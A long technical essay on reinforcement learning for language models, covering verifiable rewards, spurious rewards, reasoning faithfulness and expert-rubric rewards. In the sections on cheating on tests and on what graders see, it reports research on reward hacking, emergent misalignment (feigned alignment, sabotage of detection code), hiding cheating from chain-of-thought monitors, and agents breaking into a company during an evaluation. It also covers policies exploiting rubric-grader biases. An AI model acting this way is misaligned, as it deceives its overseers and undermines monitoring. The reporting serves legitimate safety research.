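This result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that imitating a stronger model expands what a model can solve. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reward, although it is interesting that so few examples had such a large effect. The base scores are also oddly low. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had distilled from a version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at the first attempt, while DeepSeek reported 86%. A limit on response length may explain the difference, in which case some of the gain could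 come from learning to finish within the limit.

Plain RLVR did sometimes expand what a model could solve. In the same study, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such gains occur because training on solvable problems makes each step more reliable, so the model can complete longer chains of steps, much as in the earlier example with ten decision points.

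A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. That seems right. Yue and colleagues' pattern is well established for small models that train on ordinary mathematics problems. The claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model has much weaker support, because the result changes with the choice of problems, the length of training and the reward given to failures. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve. Most of these experiments used far smaller models than R1-Zero, so they provide little evidence about what larger training runs can do.

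### Gains from meaningless rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved under Clay and colleagues' random scores, also improves under other faulty rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that training raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 with random rewards. The faulty rewards often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

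Random rewards can still change a model systematically because of clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one batch. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping limit is 20%, clipping blocks further decreases once the probability falls to 0.72. It never blocks increases, because the upper limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to raise the probability of tokens the model already favours, which strengthens its existing habits.

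Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, which helps even though nothing runs the code. The share of responses that do this rose from 65% to over 90% under both correct and faulty rewards.

This matters for the dispute about new abilities because much of the evidence comes from Qwen models, and Chen and colleagues used this same model. A convincing test of what a model learns from a reward needs a comparison with random rewards and, preferably, models from more than one family.

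### Correct answers and the reasoning behind them

A checker that reads only the final answer rewards bad reasoning as much as good reasoning whenever the answer is right. The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, and whether a reader could work out the answer from that reasoning alone.

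To measure causal importance, they cut off the reasoning after k tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to the answer it originally reached, and p_T the probability with all T tokens of reasoning in place. The score is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the model gives its final answer 95% probability after one word of reasoning and 95% at the end, the score is close to zero. It had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning.

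The sufficiency test removes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. This is a lenient test, because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In one matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

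To test whether the model was using its reasoning at all, Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answers were about as accurate as those with reasoning, and on average 5 points better. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. This suggests that RLVR preserves useful reasoning when the model needs it to find the answer, and may let it deteriorate when the model can do without it. The tasks were fairly simple, so the problem may be smaller on harder ones.

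A little imitation learning fixed much of this. For eight tasks on which both measures were near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of worked reasoning from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, before the usual RLVR. Causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1, while accuracy also improved.

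Adding either measure to the reward also worked and did not lower accuracy. A model could cheat on the sufficiency reward by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gain remained when the researchers removed such restatements and measured again.

### Cheating on tests, and how it spreads

For any finite set of tests, a program could pass them all without doing the job. A model may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it may interfere with the software that runs the tests. If either earns a reward, training makes it more common. This is called reward hacking. It differs from the convincing errors that misled human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study because here the checker works exactly as written.

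Better tests can stop a particular way of cheating, but cheating may also change how a model behaves in other situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

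The model also began to cooperate with malicious users, to reason about harmful goals and to pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of misbehaviour, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

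Preventing the cheating worked, and so did using more varied prompts in safety training. The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This result fits the persona hypothesis, as does the insecure-code experiment in which explicitly asking for insecure code removed the broader misbehaviour.

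The researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way but not how often it does in ordinary training. Inoculation prompting does not remove the model's habit of cheating, so developers still have to repair the tests.

Models can also investigate the scoring system outside training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

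### What graders may see

Models often reveal cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. Penalising this during training may only teach them to hide the cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI lowered the reward when a second model detected an intention to cheat in the chain of thought. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but hid its intention.

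OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from graders during reinforcement learning. The grader scores only the model's final answer or actions, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning admits a shortcut or merely sounds good. This keeps the chain of thought more useful to people who monitor it for misbehaviour.

Training still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the score affects every token in the response, including those the grader never saw. If honest remarks about a shortcut tend to come before low-scoring answers, training will make those remarks rarer.

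Hiding the reasoning also rules out rewards that would improve it, such as DeepSeek's language reward and Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward. DeepSeek chose a compromise when it trained R1 on general requests. Its helpfulness reward model read only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while its safety reward model read the whole response, because harmful content could appear in the reasoning or the summary.

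## Rewards built from expert rubrics

A program could score R1's mathematics answers, but DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for general requests. Most professional advice is also hard for a program to score. Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight for an hour and the pain is spreading to their left arm. Many different answers would be good, so a program has no single reference answer to compare with. It could still check surface features, but passing those checks guarantees very little. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) points out that nonsense can pass IFEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

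If a physician compares two answers and prefers the one that tells the user to call an ambulance, the comparison doesn't record the reason. The physician could instead write that reason down as a grading criterion. A legal memo can reach its conclusion by several routes and a research plan has no answer key, but a lawyer or scientist can often list what a good one must contain. That list becomes the rubric, and a model grader can apply it to every response during training.

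### How an expert writes a rubric

Mehta and colleagues describe the process used at their employer, Surge AI, which sells expert-written data. An expert writes a prompt like those that come up at work, along with a reference response that shows what a good answer looks like. Before writing any criteria, the expert reads several models' responses and restates what the user wants and why. In one example, a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary, even though the user already writes fluently.

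Each criterion should test one thing, but splitting criteria too finely can let wrong answers pass. If an expert splits "recommends 150 units" into "gives a dose" and "states the unit", a response with a dangerously wrong dose would satisfy both. Mehta and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest criteria that are still meaningful.

The expert also tests each criterion on the model grader. The expert marks the reference response by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart". The expert fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely. For factual points, experts put the correct answer into the criterion, so that the grader only has to compare the response with it. A second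 expert then reviews the rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

Responses rarely meet every criterion when each prompt has 10 to 40 of them. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. In June 2026, the best model on Surge AI's public set of 75 prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. In training, partial credit still gives a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria a higher reward than one that meets 15.

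### The people who do this work

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten per conversation. The criteria cover, among other things, accuracy, communication and whether the response takes the context into account. HealthBench is an evaluation, but researchers have also trained models on its rubrics.

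Expert feedback is now a large business. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told CNN that the market was worth at least $17 billion. The CNN report, Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (February 2026), describes the work of Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now works with Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Chiao asks about cases from her own career, both as a patient would and in the jargon of an intake form. When a response seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she works out what a safe one would need. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write rubrics, and then grade responses against them.

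Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026. Dermatologists could earn up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Contractors must install time-tracking software, partly because Mercor caught some of them using AI to write their critiques. A developer who pays for expert judgement may therefore receive a model's output instead. Some contractors had mixed feelings about training a system that might take their jobs. An academic objected to contract terms that she read as giving a client rights to her papers, though Mercor says the terms cover only material that workers choose to use on a project.

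Expert rubrics are expensive. If each criterion took ten minutes to write and review, a collection the size of HealthBench would take about 8,000 hours and cost about $2 million at $250 an hour. Chen and colleagues identify cost as the main limitation of expert-written rubrics, which is why many researchers have models write rubrics instead.

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. (They work at Scale AI, which also sells expert data.) In the explicit method, the grader gives each criterion j a verdict c_j, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With w_j for the criterion's weight, the reward is

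r(x, y) = Σ w_j × c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

In the implicit method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. The rubric labels each criterion with a word such as "Essential" or "Optional", so nobody has to choose numerical weights. But a low score doesn't show which criteria the response failed.

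The weighted sum can produce a badly wrong score even when every verdict is correct. The table applies the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used to an invented rubric for the user with chest pain. Answer A explains the symptoms carefully but never mentions emergency care. Answer B only tells the user to call an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: urges emergency care now | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
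| Important: explains which symptoms are warning signs | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Optional: describes the tests a hospital will run | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitfall: avoids saying the pain is probably harmless | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Answers A and B both earn 1.9 out of 2.9 points, so they receive the same reward, even though A could lead to the user's death and B could save their life. A complete answer would earn all 2.9 points, but if none of the sampled responses mentions emergency care, answer A may well score highest in its group, and training will make it more common.

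An empty response also scores 0.31, because it avoids the pitfall. This does no harm under GRPO. Turning the pitfall into a penalty of the same size would lower every response's reward by 0.31, but that shift would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

A developer could give emergency care a much larger weight. The weight would have to be 7.6 to bring answer A down to 0.2. But answer B would then score 0.89, so adding anything useful to the instruction to call an ambulance would earn the model little extra reward.

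*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct veto, setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Answer A would then get 0, while answer B would keep its 0.66. But when every response in a group fails the same essential criterion, they all get 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if some came closer than others. One mistaken verdict from the grader can also reduce a good answer's reward to 0.

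Yu and colleagues at Huawei also use a program wherever a criterion has an exact answer. A model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. They used model-written rubrics to train a vision-language model on visual questions. Across 15 benchmarks, its average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data. These gains come from the whole method, so we can't tell how much the veto helped.

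Mehta and colleagues give a formula that lies between a veto and a plain sum. It divides the criteria into required, bonus and penalty criteria:

r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

Suppose emergency care is the only required criterion, the warning signs and hospital tests are bonuses, and α is 0.3. Answer A then scores 0.3 and answer B scores 1. Unlike a veto, this scoring still ranks the responses that fail the required criterion, so GRPO can learn from them. But Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required in their instruction-following experiment, so it didn't test this idea.

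With the implicit method, the grader might notice that answer A is dangerous and give it a low score, but this isn't certain. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that compared two responses to a programming request. The grader noted that one lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Testing rubrics as rewards

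Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with reference answers from experts or stronger models. They used GPT-4o to write rubrics for the medical prompts and o3-mini for the science prompts. They describe the rubrics as having 7 to 20 criteria, though the average was only 7.5.

One of the medical prompts shows what a reference answer contributes. A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. The two criteria with the most weight in the rubric require the response to use the formula and to recommend the smaller dose. A model that wrote the rubric from the question alone might well have treated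 780 as the correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly weak model, to grade them. For comparison, they trained other copies on scores from 1 to 10 that the same grader gave without a rubric. The implicit method did best overall, with relative gains over this plain scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA result is useful evidence because those questions have an answer key, so the model can't score well just by writing what a rubric grader rewards.

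Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same list of general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, probably because a general list doesn't specify which information is correct or which mistakes are likely.

The comparison of rubric sources used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric methods compared were implicit.

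| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain scoring | 23.9% |
| Scoring against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model scored lowest when it learned to imitate expert answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and highest when it was rewarded for meeting criteria that another model had written from those answers. Imitation trains the model towards one particular wording, whereas any response with the right content can meet the criteria. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SFT, because it was the only method that didn't use GPT-4o-mini as a grader during training, and the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a grader in evaluation.

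A reference answer improved plain scoring by 7.8 points, and model-written rubrics without a reference improved it by 8.1. Breaking the judgement into criteria therefore helped about as much as showing the grader a good answer. The 0.3-point gap is too small to show a real difference, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" reference-based scoring. Using both rubrics and a reference improved plain scoring by 12 points.

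Physician-written rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers. I would expect the physicians' rubrics to have an advantage, since physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. The model-written rubrics' one-point lead may be noise, because a very similar recipe scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. The result suggests that experts can contribute their knowledge by writing reference answers instead of rubrics. A physician who writes a good answer has already supplied much of what the criteria need, and a model can supply the rest.

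Other comparisons in the paper support this. Without reference answers, the choice of model to write the rubrics made little difference. Scores ranged from 31.1% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o, and even rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%.

Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to help, because predicting a model's most common or most dangerous mistakes takes experience in the field. If so, clinicians could help more by writing pitfalls than by listing what a good answer should contain.

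### Results with rubrics from experts

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with expert-written rubrics, using GPT-5-mini as the grader. Most of the prompts were office tasks such as business writing and scheduling. On held-out prompts, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model roughly 60 times larger without this training. The trained model also improved on two benchmarks from other organisations, by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. The largest gain there, 22.1 points, was in keeping to earlier instructions over a long conversation, even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues think tracking many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one by one.

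This is a large improvement from so little data, and the results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the model merely learned its grader's quirks. But the result comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't train a copy of the model on model-written rubrics for the same prompts. The experiment therefore shows that expert rubrics work but leaves open whether experts need to write them. The researchers note that an earlier project with model-written rubrics gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, but that project used a different model and training method.

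Experts don't have to write a rubric for every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where the right wording can depend on regulations and in-house terms. Experts graded about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explained their grades. The researchers used these explanations to derive four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite preserves the user's intent and keeps important names and numbers. They then checked the grader's scores against expert grades they had held back.

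The reward combined this rubric with a score for the documents the search returned. Responses in a group received different rewards 44% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, which gave GRPO far more groups to learn from. A relevant document was up to 6% more likely to appear in the top three results than with pass-or-fail rewards. This improvement comes from the combined reward, so it can't be attributed to the rubric alone. The experiment is also only a weak test of financial expertise, because the training questions came from Natural Questions, a general set of search queries.

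### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Model-written rubrics look much worse in RubricBench than in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment. RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of responses in which a human had already marked one as better. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Zhang and colleagues then had each grader model choose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

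| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven graders were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. Extra computing didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Guessing would give 50%.

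The requirements missing from models' rubrics were mostly ones that the prompt didn't state. One user asked for code to convert every SQL query into another database's format, which isn't realistic. The human rubric rewarded a response that acknowledged this and handled a limited set of queries. The model's rubric required particular software tools and treated the task as possible, so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to cover everything. Another user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented one. On safety prompts, graders using their own rubrics were right only about 25–30% of the time in several set-ups. Human rubrics that specified when to refuse raised their accuracy to about 90%.

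Several differences between the experiments may explain why physicians' rubrics had so little advantage in training. In Gunjal and colleagues' best condition, the model had a reference answer, while RubricBench's graders had only the prompt. But even without references, the physicians' advantage in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment was only 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. The two experiments also measure different things, since a reward can misjudge many difficult pairs and still improve a 7-billion-parameter model on average.

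Results from finance are further evidence that the expert's answer matters more than the choice of topics. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated rubrics with expert ones on three benchmarks for financial research. Earlier generators included most of the experts' points but left out the correct values. The new method matched both the point and its value for 80.8% of expert criteria on one benchmark, 60.8% on another and 40.7% on the third. The expert rubrics in the third included many facts that the question hadn't asked for, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. RubricBench has a similar weakness, because it counts even a sensible criterion from a model as irrelevant if it matches nothing in the human rubric.

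Model-written rubrics are also getting better. On HealthBench, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics resembled physicians' more closely when the models first saw human rubrics for similar questions. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses no human rubrics. It writes several candidate rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a set of example responses, adds criteria for flaws it missed, and removes shallow criteria. Scores from the resulting rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best rival generator. Training Qwen3.5-9B on Rubricon's rubrics gave a HealthBench result 4.5% better than training on another generator's, but this doesn't show how they would compare with physicians' rubrics.

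Given these results, I doubt it is worth paying experts to write a full rubric for every training prompt when good reference answers exist. Their time is probably better spent on those answers, on likely mistakes, and on prompts where the right response is to refuse, ask a question or say that the task can't be done.

### What experts can't put into criteria

Chiao told CNN that experience gives a doctor a "gut feeling" from sitting with a patient and noticing something beyond their history, lab results and words. This is hard to teach a chat model, partly because the model never sees the patient and partly because experts may be unable to say what they noticed, even when they are right. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and a rubric can include only the part of it that someone manages to put into words.

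Experts also judge how the parts of an answer work together. A description of hospital tests may reassure a user who has already called an ambulance but delay one who hasn't. A weighted sum gives the description the same 0.3 points in both cases. An expert could write a criterion for each case, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. The implicit method lets the grader weigh such combinations itself, so it relies on the grader's judgement where the expert has given none.

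Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for making a model funnier. The difficulty here was that people disagree about what is funny, as Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN. He said the company would need experts who understand how humour varies from place to place. More precise criteria from the same comedians would only describe the *Lampoon*'s sense of humour more exactly, so they wouldn't solve this problem.

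Bansal and colleagues' method can be used to estimate how much a rubric leaves out. Their experts both graded the rewrites and explained their grades, so the researchers could check whether the criteria reproduced grades that weren't used to write the criteria. If a careful grader follows the criteria and still disagrees with the experts, the experts are probably using something they didn't write down. In RubricBench, even the best grader with a human rubric disagreed with the human choice about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to grader errors and ambiguity about which response is better, and add that yes-or-no criteria may miss nuance in creative writing.

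Quality control can remove expert judgement too. RubricBench's senior reviewers kept only the criteria the annotators agreed on and dropped any that seemed subjective or ambiguous. This makes verdicts more consistent, but a criterion that only one of two experts thought of may be either a mistake or something the other missed.

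## When a higher rubric score means a worse answer

A rubric score can go up while the answers get worse. This can happen when the grader credits a criterion the response didn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose a response tells a user with chest pain to "see a doctor soon". If the grader counts this as urging emergency care, it has made a mistake that a better grader would avoid. Now suppose the response does urge emergency care but also recommends a dangerous drug, and no criterion mentions drugs. The grader can then judge every criterion correctly and still give a score that is far too high.

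Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. One model graded the responses during training. Afterwards, three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the graders. The researchers also had the three models compare answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric, to look for gaps in the rubrics.

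The researchers repeated the training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three reference graders on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

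### Criteria that the grader wrongly credits

During training, a policy can learn to meet more criteria, or it can learn to write responses that the grader wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues compared verdicts every 25 training steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the training grader had rejected it at the previous check and now accepted it. They then defined

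exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Training larger models with GPT-4o-mini didn't help, as the medical rate still rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

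The rate of false credits can rise simply because real gains become rarer. If 39 of 100 new credits are false early on, and later 39 of 60 are, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of false credits is the same. Other measurements suggest, however, that the answers did get somewhat worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reference graders' average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader therefore improved the model at first, but further training undid about a fifth of the HealthBench gain.

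GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The criteria and responses in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | 36.0% | Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive | "Call an ambulance." |
| Only implied | 34.6% | States that pain spreading to the arm can be a sign of a heart attack | "Your symptoms need urgent attention." |
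| Loosely matched | 29.4% | Advises chewing an aspirin while waiting | "Take a painkiller while you wait." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. The graders already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions probably wouldn't solve the problem. An expert could split "call an ambulance and don't drive" into two criteria, but splitting has its own risk, as Mehta and colleagues warn in the case of a dose and its unit.

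### Which grader biases a policy discovers

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias to the reward. One grader scores the response against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

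They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the bonus for a particular format on HealthBench, probably because it so rarely wrote blessing phrases in the first case or used the format in the second.

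The timing varied widely among the other six. For each bias, Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
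| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers. A plausible explanation is that the ordinary rubric reward makes good answers more frequent, and the feature with them, so the model collects the bonus more often. Self-praise appeared mainly in poor answers, so the rubric reward discouraged it for hundreds of steps. Six runs of one small model are not much evidence, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the size of the bonus. The pattern also suggests that the biases a policy finds first, likely including a bias toward length, will be the hardest to notice because the feature looks like part of a good answer.

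Once a model finds a bias, it seems to exploit it faster when it can easily produce the feature it rewards. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise 95–100% of the time but the format only 66% of the time, and the format was also the slowest to spread.

A bias that is discovered late can still do a lot of damage. The model's HealthBench score started at 42.8, rose to 47.4 when the model was trained without a bias, and fell to 36.1 when it was trained with the self-praise bonus.

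### What the rubric leaves out

A strong grader prevents many wrong credits, so one might expect the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to give better answers than before. Judged by the rubrics, it did. The three reference graders preferred its answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the trained model lost ground:

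| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' emphasis on what an answer includes. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% went to criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

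*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, reproduces a rubric, also from RubricHub, for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some ask for brevity, while others require a numbered list of anatomical factors, a separate section headed "Upper Age Limit", and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the condition.

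Even a criterion against errors may do little to discourage long answers. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for content and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. Each claim the model makes has a 10% chance of being false. An answer with 10 claims meets three content criteria and has a 35% chance of being free of errors, so its expected reward is about 0.33. An answer with 30 claims is almost certain to contain an error, but it meets six content criteria, so its expected reward is about 0.60. The longer answer contains three false claims on average instead of one, but false claims after the first don't lower the reward any further.

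The data fit this account. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the explanation by training on rubrics with more penalties.

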